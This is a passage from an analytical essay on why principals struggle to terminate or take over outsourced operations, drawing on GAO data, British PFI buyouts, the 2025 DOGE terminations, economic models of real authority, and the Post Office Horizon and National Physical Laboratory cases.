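The contract for the TSSAM, a stealthy cruise missile, was the only fixed-price one of the eight. Its termination costs were the highest in the group at $172 million, or 6% of the price. But more than 13% of the work remained, so termination still cost less than completion. The contractor claimed to have spent about $3 billion on work priced at $2.47 billion. The government did not have to cover the overrun, and the contractor lost more than $559 million.

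After cancelling the Crusader howitzer in 2002, the Army transferred almost 26,000 types of item from it, worth more than $150 million, to a new cannon programme. It also reused property from the Comanche. Sometimes finishing a contract makes more sense than terminating it. After the Air Force cancelled its E-10A radar plane, it completed the separate contract for the aircraft itself because only one payment remained. Under that contract's commercial terms, termination would have left the Air Force with nothing.

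The Air Force's reversal over the C-130J cargo plane shows how an estimate of termination costs can be enough to discourage an agency from terminating a contract. The Air Force had wanted to terminate to save money, and even its highest estimate of those costs was below the contract price. But an agency with that aim needs to save enough to justify giving up what it was buying.

GAO's comparison also leaves out much of what a customer cares about. A settlement excludes any damage to the communities that lose work, as well as the costs of old equipment and replacement contracts mentioned above. After the TSSAM failed, for instance, the Air Force and Navy developed another stealthy cruise missile, the JASSM, and the TSSAM settlement includes none of that cost. The study is good evidence that fear of the settlement is a poor reason to continue an unwanted contract, but it is much weaker evidence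 about an operation that has to continue.

### Voluntary termination in Britain

When a British hospital trust or other public authority voluntarily terminates a Private Finance Initiative (PFI) contract, the Treasury's standard terms aim to leave lenders and investors roughly where they would have been if the contract had continued. A different formula applies if the project company defaults, as happened at the unfinished Royal Liverpool hospital.

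The authority first repays the project company's outstanding loans and pays to unwind the company's interest-rate hedges. Project companies often borrow at a variable rate and then use a swap, a contract with a bank, to fix their payments. If market rates have fallen since then, the bank charges the company for the above-market fixed payments it loses when the swap ends. If rates have risen, ending the swap can produce a gain that reduces the authority's bill.

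The authority then covers the costs of redundancies and of breaking subcontracts, and compensates the investors. The standard terms offer three ways to calculate that compensation: topping up past payments until investors have earned the return in the original financial model, paying the market value of their stake, or paying today's value of the future distributions forecast in that model.

Suppose a hospital has ten years left on its contract. The project company owes £60 million, all due at the end for simplicity, and a swap fixes its interest rate at 5%. Market rates are now 3%. Investors expect £2 million a year, and the return in the original model was 12%.

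| Payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Loan | Outstanding debt | £60.0m |
| Swap | 2% of £60m a year for ten years, valued at 3% | £10.2m |
| Investors | £2m a year for ten years, valued at 12% | £11.3m |
| Subcontracts and redundancy | Assumed | £2.0m |
| Total | | £83.5m |

The hospital must pay £83.5 million at once, and it must still pay someone to clean and maintain the building. But it no longer has to pay the project company's interest, its investors' distributions or the £60 million due at the end. If the hospital can borrow at 3%, those future payments are worth about £87.3 million today, so ending the contract would save it nearly £4 million.

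The saving comes from the investors' share. For a hospital that borrows at 3%, payments of £2 million a year for ten years are worth about £17 million, but the formula lets it buy them out for £11.3 million. Replacing a 5% loan with a 3% loan doesn't add to the saving, because the payment for the swap cancels the benefit of the lower rate. The result would change if the hospital had to borrow at a higher rate or if its new maintenance contract cost more than the old one.

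Northumbria Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust bought out the contract for Hexham General Hospital in 2014, with 19 years left to run. Northumberland County Council lent the trust £114.2 million, and the trust expected to save about £3.5 million a year, or some £67 million over the remaining term. The saving depended on the council being able to raise finance more cheaply than the project company.

Hexham was a success on those terms, but a trust without a willing lender could not have done the same, even if it expected large long-term savings. The trust was also buying out the finance on a working hospital, so it did not need a replacement, whereas the agency in the American example had to find another company to finish its system. The contract for the Cumberland Infirmary in Carlisle, one of the first PFI hospitals, has also ended early.

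### Why one exit costs so much more than the other

Most of the difference comes from who has paid for the work before the termination. The US government often pays its contractors as they go. By the time the Army terminated, the Comanche contractors had incurred more than $2.3 billion in costs, but the Army had already paid most of that. In a PFI project, lenders and investors pay for the building, and the authority repays them over decades. If the authority terminates early, it owes the rest at once.

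A PFI hospital would still be expensive to leave under the American formula, because the formula pays for completed work, including a finished building. In the example, the £60 million loan makes up more than 70% of the termination payment, and an authority that kept the building would have to pay for it under any fair formula. GAO noted a milder version of this problem in long American contracts. If a contractor buys five years of materials at the start and the government ends the contract after two, the government pays for three years of materials it does not need.

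But the British formula compensates PFI investors for returns they have not yet earned, while an American contractor loses its expected profit on unfinished work. The argument for compensating investors is that they put in their money at the start and recover it slowly, so they would demand a higher return, or refuse to invest, if the authority could take the building back halfway through and pay only the debt. American contractors may also charge more because the government can end the contract, but that cost is hidden in their bids.

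The two formulas differ most when the operator has done poorly without quite defaulting. The American settlement falls if the contractor was heading for a loss. A British authority that compensates investors according to the original financial model pays them the return they originally expected, even if the project has since done worse. Only the market-value method accounts for the worse performance. An authority that is unhappy with its operator but cannot prove default may therefore have to pay as though the project had gone to plan.

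## How often the two rights are used

In three counts covering different countries and periods, roughly 4% to 5% of infrastructure partnerships had ended early. US federal agencies terminate hundreds of contracts a year, most of them small, and in 2025 they carried out an unusual wave of terminations under orders from the President. There seems to be no systematic count of step-ins. The rights can be useful even when they are rarely used, as the example of the coal mine's manager showed.

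### Partnerships that ended early

The largest count is in the World Bank's *Hidden Debt*, which analyses projects in developing countries. The Global Infrastructure Hub (GI Hub), set up by the G20 governments, drew a random sample of 275 projects worldwide and kept the 250 for which it found enough information. Whitfield's *PFI/PPP Buyouts, Bailouts, Terminations and Major Problem Contracts in UK* (2017) lists UK contracts that authorities had bought out or terminated. Whitfield wants the government to end private finance altogether, and the report's cost estimates are more disputable than its counts.

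| Projects | Period | What counts as an early ending | Early endings |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 3,977 in developing countries | 1990–2018 | The private party sold or gave its shares back to the government, or stopped operating | 167 (4.2%) |
| 250 worldwide | Financing agreed 2005–2015 | Either side terminated the contract | 13 (5.2%) |
| Over 800 in the United Kingdom | Early 1990s to early 2017 | 11 buyouts and 20 terminations | 31 (just under 4%) |

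The percentages are similar partly by coincidence, because the definitions differ. None of the counts separates out the cases where an authority chose to leave without alleging fault. Of the 13 terminations GI Hub found, the company alone ended one, at a small hydropower plant in Brazil. In two port projects, in Ecuador and India, both sides claimed to have ended the contract. The contract for a São Paulo metro line ended because the company was late with construction, which is closer to termination for default. The World Bank's definition also includes companies that chose to leave.

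Authorities that terminated contracts generally did so before the project was operating. The contracts for an Italian road link and an Indian highway ended before construction started, and Jordan decided to expand an existing port instead of building a new one. Nobody depended on these services yet, so the cases show that authorities can stop a project, but not that they can replace an operator while keeping a service running.

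The raw counts also understate how many projects will eventually end early, because most of the projects are young. Only one in GI Hub's sample had reached the stage of handing the asset back to the authority. *Hidden Debt* corrects for this with a survival estimate, which compares the failures at each stage of a contract with the number of projects still running at that stage. Suppose 4% of projects fail in the first half of their term, and 4% of those that enter the second half fail there. The share that survives to the end is then:

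0.96 × 0.96 = 92%

If few projects had yet reached the second half, a raw count would show a failure rate of little more than 4%. *Hidden Debt* also estimates from the real data that 92% of projects would run to the end of the contract, so about one in twelve would end early. The risk of ending early rises over the first fifth of the contract, stays near that level until halfway and then mostly falls.

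Official British data don't give a total, because the Treasury removes bought-out and terminated projects from its annual list. Transport for London alone accounts for eight of the 31 cases that Whitfield found, which may reflect its money and expertise as much as the quality of its contractors.

### American terminations before 2025

The Defense Contract Management Agency, which settles terminated contracts, processed about 600 terminations for convenience in fiscal year 2006. Only 10% of these involved cancelled items worth more than $1 million, according to GAO's 2008 study of weapons contracts. The Defense Department had terminated fewer than a dozen contracts worth over $100 million since 1995. Many terminations happen because the department no longer needs what it ordered. After the Gulf War, for example, it ended contracts for large quantities of packaged meals.

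The figure of 600 does not give a termination rate, because GAO did not report how many contracts the department could have terminated. The figure also excludes terminations that military offices handled themselves, as the Army did with the Comanche helicopter. GAO found no readily available figures for civilian agencies, so there is no good baseline for judging their terminations in 2025.

### The 2025 wave

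In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending. Over the next few weeks he ordered agencies to end "equity-related" contracts and to review others with DOGE's help.

The Department of Homeland Security reviewed more than 17,000 contracts and sorted them by how much its work depended on them. According to GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, the department ended 438 contracts wholly or partly between 20 January and 30 September, equal to less than 3% of the number it reviewed. It had reported 521, but its list contained 44 duplicates and some agreements that GAO does not count as contracts for this purpose. Federal records do not distinguish complete from partial terminations, so the 438 include some contracts that are still running.

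The department had committed $1.67 billion to these contracts before it terminated them. By the end of March 2026 it had released $249 million but committed another $157 million, for purposes such as settlements and work that continued under partly terminated contracts. The net release was $92 million, or about 6% of the original commitment. The department cut some project management work from one headquarters support contract, then added more than $48 million for the rest. It also ended a contract for staff who processed migrants in Del Rio, Texas, because it had closed its temporary facilities there. Of the more than $194 million it had committed to that contract, it released only about $211,000.

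The department's website listed more than $10.5 billion in possible avoided costs. Nearly $10 billion of this came from 30 information technology agreements under which the department could have placed orders over ten years. GAO leaves such agreements out of the 438 because they commit little or no money until an agency orders something. The $92 million and the $10.5 billion refer largely to different contracts, so the gap between them is not a simple measure of exaggeration.

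The larger figure is still misleading, because the department kept buying information technology. In fiscal year 2025 it committed more than $1.7 billion through existing government-wide contracts to meet the same requirements. At that rate, the replacement orders would total more than $10 billion after six years. GAO did not estimate how much work from the 438 other contracts moved elsewhere, but it warned that any replacement work would reduce the $92 million saving.

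The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) made deeper cuts. It had over 3,000 active contracts in January 2025 and by July had decided to cancel 344, according to *The IRS Cancelled Contracts Potentially Saving Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS had not yet formally cancelled 116 of the 344. The potential savings were $645 million, of which $440 million was for future work it had an option to buy but might never have bought. The other $205 million was money it had committed but not spent, and contractors could still claim some of that in settlements.

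Of the contracts the IRS chose to cancel, 115 involved services to taxpayers, including expert testimony in tax cases and improvements to electronic filing. TIGTA examined eight cancelled contracts of this kind, and the IRS expected its existing employees to take over the work. For two of the eight, officials had not assessed whether the contracts included services to taxpayers. For another, the IRS could not tell whether anyone had made that assessment, because every employee connected with the contract had left.

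DOGE published a government-wide list of contract terminations and savings called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026, the list covered 13,476 contracts and $61 billion in claimed savings. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that only 43% of those savings came from contracts that agencies had wholly or partly terminated. Another $27.4 billion came from 2,503 contracts with no termination on record. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since the US Agency for International Development lost staff before it could update its records. DOGE had given too little information for GAO to find the contracts behind the remaining savings.

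GAO also examined 21 of the listed contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. DOGE had claimed savings of $7.5 billion on them, but the agencies had released $77.8 million, about 1% of that. Some agencies had also lowered the maximum value of contracts, which may or may not avoid spending later. In one case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million of optional future work from a $43.5 million contract for modernising financial management. It then extended the contract by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work. An Air Force official told GAO that this approach can raise costs, for instance through higher labour rates.

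### Evidence on step-ins

Some takeovers are well known, such as those of Birmingham prison and several British rail operators. But a private customer that takes over part of a supplier's work has little reason to announce it, so most of what outsiders know about how often this happens comes from lawyers. The law firm Bristows believes that customers rarely use step-in rights. Morrison & Foerster lawyers, writing on JD Supra, consider the rights standard in outsourcing and say suppliers often complain about unrealistic demands for them. Some customers want to be able to step in when a failure is merely imminent.

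This testimony comes from people who negotiate such contracts, but they do not say how many step-ins they have seen. Lawyers may also be more likely to hear about a takeover that ends in a dispute than about one that goes smoothly.

One reason customers rarely stepped in may be that few contracts allowed it. *An Empirical Examination of Business Outsourcing Transactions* (Geis, 2010) covers 60 contracts that companies signed between 1994 and 2007. Only one, for an ordinary software project, let the customer run part of the supplier's operation if results were disappointing, while 44 allowed termination for convenience, usually by the customer alone and for a fee. Geis warns that the sample may not be representative, and the lawyers may be describing later contracts or more heavily regulated industries.

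### Why a right may go unused

Suppose 100 customers can leave their contracts at will, and two do so in a year. Some of the other 98 may have suppliers who work hard because they fear losing the contract, while others may have suppliers who would work hard anyway. Some may have threatened to leave and won better terms. The rest may be unhappy but unable to afford a replacement. To tell these customers apart, it would help to know whether customers left, bargained or put up with it when their suppliers performed badly.

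Renegotiation is common in public-private partnerships. GI Hub found 48 renegotiations among the 146 projects for which it had data, or about one in three. The rate was 58% in Latin America and 42% in transport. Nearly all the projects still had years to run, so the final rate will probably be higher.

Not all 48 should be counted as successes for the threat of termination. The most common cause was an increase in the cost of construction or operation, and the most common result was a change in the tariffs that users pay. That pattern fits a company asking for relief at least as well as it fits an authority demanding better service. An authority that could not replace the company might have had to agree. Telling these cases apart would require knowing who asked for each renegotiation and who gained from it.

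#### How an unused right can deter

In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) explain what makes a threat to leave credible. They study agreements in which a large company, usually a pharmaceutical firm, pays a smaller biotechnology firm to research a drug. The researchers may prefer to spend the money on other projects or on academic work that improves their reputation. If the parties have already identified a promising compound, the contract can specify the experiments. Otherwise, the funder may see the researchers diverting its money but be unable to prove it in court.

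The proposed solution gives the funder a right to leave at will. If it leaves, it also gets the rights to the researchers' wider discoveries. Suppose the drug is worth $100 million to the funder if the researchers concentrate on it and $40 million if they divert the money. Leaving halves the drug's value, because the funder has to find a new partner. The wider discoveries are worth $10 million to the researchers if they concentrate on the drug and $50 million if they don't, but the funder could get only a tenth of that value from them. Leaving aside the initial funding, the funder's choices are:

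| What the researchers do | Value to the funder if it stays | Value to the funder if it leaves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concentrate on the drug | $100m | $51m |
| Divert the money | $40m | $25m |

With these figures, the funder's threat to leave is not credible, because the funder does better by staying even if the researchers divert the money, and the researchers know it. The contract therefore requires the funder to pay them an extra $16 million if it stays. Staying is then worth only $24 million to the funder if the researchers diverted the money, so it would leave, and $84 million if they concentrated on the drug, so it would stay.

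Researchers who divert the money now lose both the payment and their discoveries. If they concentrate on the drug, they receive $16 million and keep discoveries worth $10 million. Because the funder can leave on these terms, the researchers work on the drug, and the funder never has to use its right.

Deterrence costs more when the operator is harder to replace. If the drug were worth nothing without the original researchers, a funder that left after a diversion would have only the $5 million from the wider discoveries. The payment for staying would have to exceed $35 million to make the threat to leave credible.

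Lerner and Malmendier tested the theory on 580 agreements from 1980 to 2001. About 39% gave the funder an exit right that they class as unconditional, and 11% combined such a right with broad rights to the research. Their definition covers termination for breach as well as termination for convenience, because in practice the funder can leave first and let the other side go to court.

Lerner and Malmendier found the combination in 15% of agreements that did not identify a specific drug candidate and 9% of the others. The difference remained after they controlled for features such as the research firm's finances and patents. The exit right by itself was no more common when the work was hard to specify. This pattern supports the idea that the parties wanted a deterrent, and that it depended on what the funder could take when it left. But Lerner and Malmendier counted clauses, not terminations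 or successful drugs, so they do not show that the deterrent worked.

#### Exit rights as a substitute for control

Customers who value an exit right might accept less control over the supplier's daily work to get one. Geis tested this by sorting the 60 outsourcing contracts into three groups, according to how closely they tied the supplier to the customer through financial incentives, monitoring and control. In the model that covered all 60 contracts, customers with easier exits tended to have looser contracts. The link was not statistically significant in two other models, which covered only 47 and 35 contracts because some data were missing.

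Geis treats this as loose evidence that customers who can walk away worry less about control. It also slightly weakens the view that exit rights are generally useless in practice, since customers would be unwise to give up control for a right they could not use. But Geis could not measure how much most customers would have to pay to leave, and so counted a contract as easy to leave if it contained the right clauses, even if the exit fee was high.

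#### What changed in 2025

In 2025, American agencies suddenly became more willing to terminate contracts. The change was too sudden to be explained by thousands of contractors all starting to perform badly in January. Agencies already had the legal right to terminate, and the President's orders gave them a strong reason to use it. At least some of their earlier restraint must therefore have come from not wanting to end contracts rather than being unable to.

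That conclusion applies mainly to work the agencies thought they could do without. Homeland Security kept the great majority of its contracts even after searching for savings, though it may have kept many of them because they were good value. Heavy use also does not prove that the agencies ended up better off. The Air Force cut work from a contract and then paid the same company to finish it, and the IRS cancelled services without always checking how taxpayers would be affected.

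Terminations that officials considered and then dropped give more direct evidence about why a right goes unused. DOGE selected for termination a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. It agreed to keep the contract after defence officials explained what the work involved, although its website continued to claim $1.7 billion in savings. For the C-130J, as described earlier, the main obstacle was the estimated cost of termination. Neither decision was a response to better work by a contractor under threat of termination.

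JP Morgan Chase was in a stronger position in 2004, when it cancelled a $5 billion outsourcing contract with IBM about 18 months into a seven-year term. According to Geis, the bank's new managers cited the contract's high cost and the strategic importance of owning the technology. They could also move the work to spare computing capacity at Bank One, which had just merged with JP Morgan.

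## Why the rights fail when the principal cannot run the operation

JP Morgan could leave IBM because it had somewhere to move the work and managers who wanted to run it. Many principals have neither. They may have a valid right to take over or terminate, and the money to do so, but be unable to use the right because they could not run the operation afterwards.

### When intervening pays

Some invented numbers illustrate what this inability costs. A well-run operation is worth 100 to the principal, and changing who runs it costs 15. If the principal could run it at 90, a takeover would leave it with 75, so it should intervene once the operator's value falls below 75. A principal who could manage only 40 would be left with 25, and should put up with the operator until its value falls below 25. The rule is:

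Intervene if: operator's value < value after a takeover − cost of switching

Even if both principals have the same contract, the first tolerates the loss of a quarter of the operation's value before it acts, while the second tolerates the loss of three-quarters. A principal who could manage only 10 would never gain from a takeover while the operation was worth anything. If the operation began to do harm, that principal would do better to stop it.

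The value after a takeover can come from a rival company instead of the principal's own staff. If a rival could run the operation at 85, the second principal's threshold would rise from 25 to 70, even though that principal had learned nothing itself. Lost capability therefore matters most where there is no rival.

The rule also treats the value after a takeover as fixed, which is optimistic, because a neglected operation is harder for anyone to run. If neglect reduces what the first principal could achieve from 90 to 60, its threshold drops from 75 to 45. A principal that waits for clearer evidence of failure may no longer gain by taking over.

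### Know-how moves to the operator

Customers often outsource work they used to do themselves. O'Connor, Kirchhoefer and Blair (2011), in *Outsourcing, Modularity, and the Theory of the Firm*, examined seven contracts under which American companies moved a substantial activity abroad, such as data management or manufacturing. In every case, the customer's own employees had done the work before. Once those employees transfer, retire or change jobs, the customer may have nobody left who knows how to do it. People who hand work to an AI system can lose the skill in a similar way.

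A public authority in a private finance contract may never have had the know-how to run the operation. The best evidence of what these authorities can do is the National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed the authorities behind 107 English PFI contracts that had recently expired or would expire within seven years, and received 75 responses. About a quarter of respondents thought they lacked the in-house skills to manage the end of the contract, about 30% expected to have too few staff, and 60% planned to hire consultants.

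Part of the reason is that most British authorities with PFI contracts, 182 of 328, have only one. The ten largest investors together own more than half of the contracts, so they can carry what they learn from one negotiation into the next.

These authorities were preparing for an ending whose date they had known for 25 or 30 years. A step-in or early termination may give them a few months. An authority that is short of skills and staff for a planned ending would probably be even less prepared for a sudden one.

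### The principal loses sight of the operation

An authority also needs to know what it would be taking over. PFI contracts make this difficult because the project company monitors its own performance and reports to the authority. About 55% of the authorities in the 2020 survey said they needed to know more about the condition of their assets. Half kept no asset register, and 30% did not monitor the company's annual maintenance spending.

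Of the respondents who had asked for information, 20% found the contractor uncooperative. Some contractors ignored requests or replied that the contract did not oblige them to answer. About 35% of all respondents said their access rights were too weak to monitor the maintenance programme properly. The company has a financial reason to keep its spending private as the contract nears its end, since it can pay its investors whatever it saves on repairs. Four of nine respondents who had already taken back their assets were dissatisfied with the assets' condition.

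The survey covers early contracts, many of which predate the Treasury's 1999 standard terms, and later contracts give authorities clearer rights. An authority that admits it needs to know more may also be more diligent than one that thinks it knows enough. But the missing asset registers are harder to dismiss, because an authority can compile at least a basic list of what is in its own building.

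The government paid £42 million that it probably did not owe for the Royal Liverpool hospital because information about the building was poor. The construction company Carillion was building the 646-bed hospital for a PFI project company when it went into liquidation in January 2018. Construction was almost complete, and the hospital trust believed it would finish within a few months. Carillion had been investigating cracks in structural beams while work continued. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion’s PFI hospital contracts* (2020), investors released money based on technical reports that tracked progress but gave no assurance about the design.

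In April 2018 the project company asked the engineers Arup to review the structure. Arup found that it needed major strengthening, which meant stripping out new fittings, wiring and heavy equipment across three floors. Further work found problems with fire protection and the external cladding. The project company could not afford the repairs, so the trust, with the government's backing, moved to terminate.

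The contract based the lenders' compensation largely on the estimated cost of finishing the hospital, so a lower estimate meant a larger payment. In September 2018 government departments used an estimate of £117 million, which was based on information from the lenders and their advisers. Dunton (2020), in *DHSC 'needlessly' paid £42m to end Carillion hospital PFI contract*, reports that Arup's work was still in draft at the time. Officials had calculated that a negotiated deal costing £51 million or less was better than the formal process, but they had not tested what would happen if the hospital cost more to finish.

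By January 2019 the trust's estimate had risen to £164 million, which would have reduced the compensation to zero. By the end of that year it was £293 million. About 100 parts of the structure needed significant repair, according to The Construction Index's *Royal Liverpool saga draws to a close* (2022). The trust took possession in July 2022, more than five years late.

The government had a reason to hurry. The trust estimated that delay would cost more than £2 million a month, and the formal process allowed the lenders to hold up construction for several months while they negotiated. At £2 million a month, though, £42 million would have covered 21 months of delay. But waiting may not have produced a better estimate. The January figure came from further work on the site after the trust had taken control, and the trust may have had no other way to learn what the hospital would cost.

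### How ignorance passes authority to the agent

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole model how a principal can keep every right to decide and still lose control. A principal and an agent must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Each has a favourite project, worth B to the principal and b to the agent. The principal gets αB from the agent's favourite, and the agent gets βb from the principal's. The fractions α and β measure how far their interests agree. Some projects would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them will not pick one at random.

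The principal and the agent can each work to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E at cost g_P(E), and the agent succeeds with probability e at cost g_A(e). Both costs rise at an increasing rate as the probability of success rises.

The principal has formal authority. If it is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's recommendation, because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

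Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

Each side keeps investigating until a slightly better chance of being informed is worth exactly what it costs. That gives two first-order conditions, in which g′ is the cost of the last bit of effort:

Principal: (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

Agent: (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The first condition means the principal has less reason to investigate when the agent is likely to be informed and shares the principal's interests, because the principal could then follow the agent's advice. The second means the agent has less reason to investigate when the principal is likely to be informed, because an informed principal would ignore the agent's proposal.

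The agent has real authority when it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The table below gives an invented example in which becoming informed gets harder for the principal as c rises. The principal's cost is cE²/2 and the agent's is 25e². The other parameters stay fixed at B = 100, b = 40 and α = 0.5.

| Principal's cost factor (c) | Principal is informed | Agent is informed | Agent has real authority | Principal's payoff |
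|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 43.8 |
| 160 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40.0 |
| 340 | 20% | 64% | 51% | 38.8 |

The principal has the same formal authority in every row, but as information becomes harder for it to get, the agent's share of decisions rises from one in 20 to about half. The staff losses and missing records described above make information harder for a principal to get.

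Aghion and Tirole's counterpoint to the case for close supervision is that the agent works harder when the principal has less control, so the principal's payoff falls by much less than its control does. A principal who often overrules its agent weakens the agent's initiative, and may then have to make decisions that nobody has properly investigated. They point out that a principal can even gain from being too overloaded to intervene often. The principal can also hand over formal authority, in which case the agent's condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e). For a given E, the agent then has more reason to investigate, as long as it would lose something by getting the principal's favourite project instead of its own.

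This is less reassuring for the principal when the two sides' interests are further apart. If the agent's favourite project were worth 10 to the principal instead of 50, the same rise in costs would cut the principal's payoff from about 42 to about 19. A project company that saves on repairs to pay its investors may be closer to that case.

Aghion and Tirole's model also leaves out the problem of carrying out a decision. Once the principal knows which project it wants, the project goes ahead. An authority considering a takeover may know that its operator is failing and what should be done about it, but have nobody to do it.

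### Systems built around one operator

The Post Office has had strong reason to learn about the faults of Horizon, the system its branches use for sales and accounts. *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* (Wise, 2026) reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 in a scandal centred on faulty versions of the software. Fujitsu has supplied Horizon services under an agreement signed in July 1999, and the Post Office has been trying to leave the agreement for years.

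In 2021 the Post Office planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to another company's cloud service by March 2023. It had a right to terminate the data-centre services and expected to use it. But the move failed for technical reasons, and the Post Office went back to Fujitsu's data centres for another year at a cost of £16.5 million. The Post Office's *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) gives "incomplete transfer of know-how" as one reason why another contractor could not take over.

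The Post Office was also building its own replacement for Horizon, called New Branch IT. When the project fell behind, the Post Office had to extend the Fujitsu contract beyond March 2025. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that it then abandoned the project and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers, with one running Horizon and another providing new software.

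That plan also needed time. In November 2025 the Post Office bought another year from Fujitsu for £41 million, to March 2027, because no new supplier could be ready when the contract expired in March 2026. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) describes a system that combines financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. It concludes that "it would not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier". The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties, since procurement rules allowed it to extend the contract without a competition only if changing contractor was impractical. But the failed move to the cloud suggests the difficulties were real.

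O'Connor and colleagues offer a way to understand the problem through modularity, the degree to which one part of a production process can work independently of the rest. A company can more easily outsource a modular activity because it and the supplier need to interact only at a few well-defined points. For the same reason, it should be easier to move the activity to another supplier. Horizon has a single, inflexible structure, so the Post Office could not easily replace the banking part, for example, and leave the rest alone.

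In May 2026 the Post Office chose Accenture to run Horizon until its replacement is ready. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* says that Accenture will take over by "transferring the knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. Accenture therefore depends on Fujitsu's cooperation. The Post Office has since agreed dates with Fujitsu for a handover in summer 2027, some months after the latest extension runs out.

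Changing operators may also create a new dependence. In 2026, the Post Office gave Accenture a contract for a separate set of back-office systems without holding a competition. It said only Accenture could do the work while keeping the services running safely for a later supplier.

### Intervening takes responsibility back

Some principals understand the problem but still hold back, because an operator can blame its failures on any instruction it received. Responsibility can shift to the principal during a step-in, as described earlier, but even informal advice can shift it long before then.

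The National Physical Laboratory maintains Britain's measurement standards, including those for time, length and mass. In 1998 the Department of Trade and Industry signed a 25-year PFI contract with Laser, a company owned jointly by Serco and John Laing, for new buildings with more than 400 laboratories. A Laing subsidiary was to design and build them for a fixed price of about £82 million. Some of the laboratories needed extremely steady temperatures, and eight had to be almost free of sound too low to hear.

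According to the National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006), the department had doubts about the design before it signed. Its evaluators suggested choosing one laboratory and asking the bidders to design it in detail, but the department did not follow this up. It expected the cost of failure to force Laser and its builder to solve the problems.

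Once construction had begun, the department hired HDR, which had designed systems for even stricter temperature control at the equivalent American laboratory. But it told HDR to avoid any comment that the builder could later claim to have relied on. If the department imposed a solution that failed, it might have to pay for the repairs and lose its right to terminate. It also wanted to keep the buildings off its balance sheet, which required the private side to bear much of the risk. For similar reasons it avoided ordering changes to the specification, even when its scientific needs changed.

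The builder kept its original temperature-control design even though it knew of the department's concerns. It made changes along the lines the department had suggested only after the finished laboratories failed their tests. Laser concluded that the air-conditioning needed to control the temperature made too much low-frequency noise in the eight quietest laboratories. Parts of the project finished almost four years late.

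The department considered terminating for default at least three times. In June 2001 it thought this would be the cheapest solution, but its lawyers warned that Laser might successfully argue that it was already fixing the problems. In November 2001 Laser relaxed the builder's obligations without the department's consent, which was a default. The department still held back, partly because it doubted that another contractor would accept the same specification. In 2003 the completion deadline had long passed, but Laser could argue that it was entitled to more time. A wrongful termination would have exposed the department to damages.

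The lenders considered using their right to step in and replace Laser, but decided against it because they thought the cost of correcting the design was too uncertain and a new contractor would know nothing of the project's complexities. By July 2004 Laser had run out of money, and in December the department paid £75 million to end the contract by agreement.

The National Audit Office judged that holding back had been sensible in one respect, because the private companies and lenders lost at least £100 million and the department avoided much of the cost of the bad design. But the department had spent about £122 million on buildings worth £85 million, and waited years for laboratories it needed. Protecting its claim against the operator had harmed the operation itself. The department would have done better to intervene before signing the contract, when it could have asked for a detailed design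 or a prototype without shifting any responsibility.

The department was much better placed than most to take over. It had kept members of its original procurement team on the project and spent almost £9 million on advisers, so it understood the buildings and their defects. After the termination it took on the remaining design risk and hired a company to manage the repairs. In 2006 it expected to finish most of the work in 2007 for £18 million, although it still had no proven design for the quietest laboratories.

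### Paying the operator to stay

An operator that knows the principal cannot replace it can ask for more money, or do less for the same money. In the earlier illustration, an operator that delivers the full 100 could raise its price by up to 25 before the capable principal would gain by leaving, or by up to 75 if the principal could manage only 40. This is the same hold-up problem that the power plant faced with its coal mine, except that the principal here has created it gradually by letting its own capability decline.

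The Physical Laboratory's new buildings stood on a little-used part of the site, so scientists could keep working in the old laboratories, although some were in poor condition. The department therefore never needed the new buildings urgently enough for Laser to use the delay to win concessions.

Other authorities have had no such alternative. The 2020 survey report describes one authority that had to spend tens of millions of pounds buying the homes it still needed when an accommodation contract ended. The report also warns that authorities that do not prepare may have to extend their contracts.

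A replacement operator can exploit the same weakness. After Carillion collapsed, contractors refused to accept the financial risk of defects in its work, so neither of its two unfinished hospitals could get a normal fixed-price contract. The Midland Metropolitan hospital, near Birmingham, attracted only one viable bidder. At the Royal Liverpool, the trust paid Laing O'Rourke a fee to manage the other contractors, with no cap on the price of the remaining work and no contractual reward for keeping costs down. Those terms may have been reasonable, since the contractors could not inspect the work hidden behind the walls, but the trusts had to bear the risk whether or not they were, because nobody else would.

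It is harder to tell whether Fujitsu has charged the Post Office for staying. The total value of the Horizon contract has grown from £847 million to £2.48 billion, but that covers 27 years of inflation and extra services. In 2024 Fujitsu seemed more willing to leave than the Post Office was to let it go. In *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*, Walton (2024), Fujitsu's head of the Post Office account, asked the Post Office to prepare to take over the services that Fujitsu was due to stop providing, and complained that it was concentrating on an extension and still needed to appoint an exit manager. The letter gives only Fujitsu's side, at a time when a public inquiry was examining both organisations. But it illustrates how a principal can become dependent on an operator through its own poor planning, even when the operator makes no effort to trap it.

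### Bad contracts and lack of money

These failures can also have causes other than lost capability. A contract may reward the wrong behaviour, or the operator may run out of money, and then even a principal with excellent staff would be in trouble.

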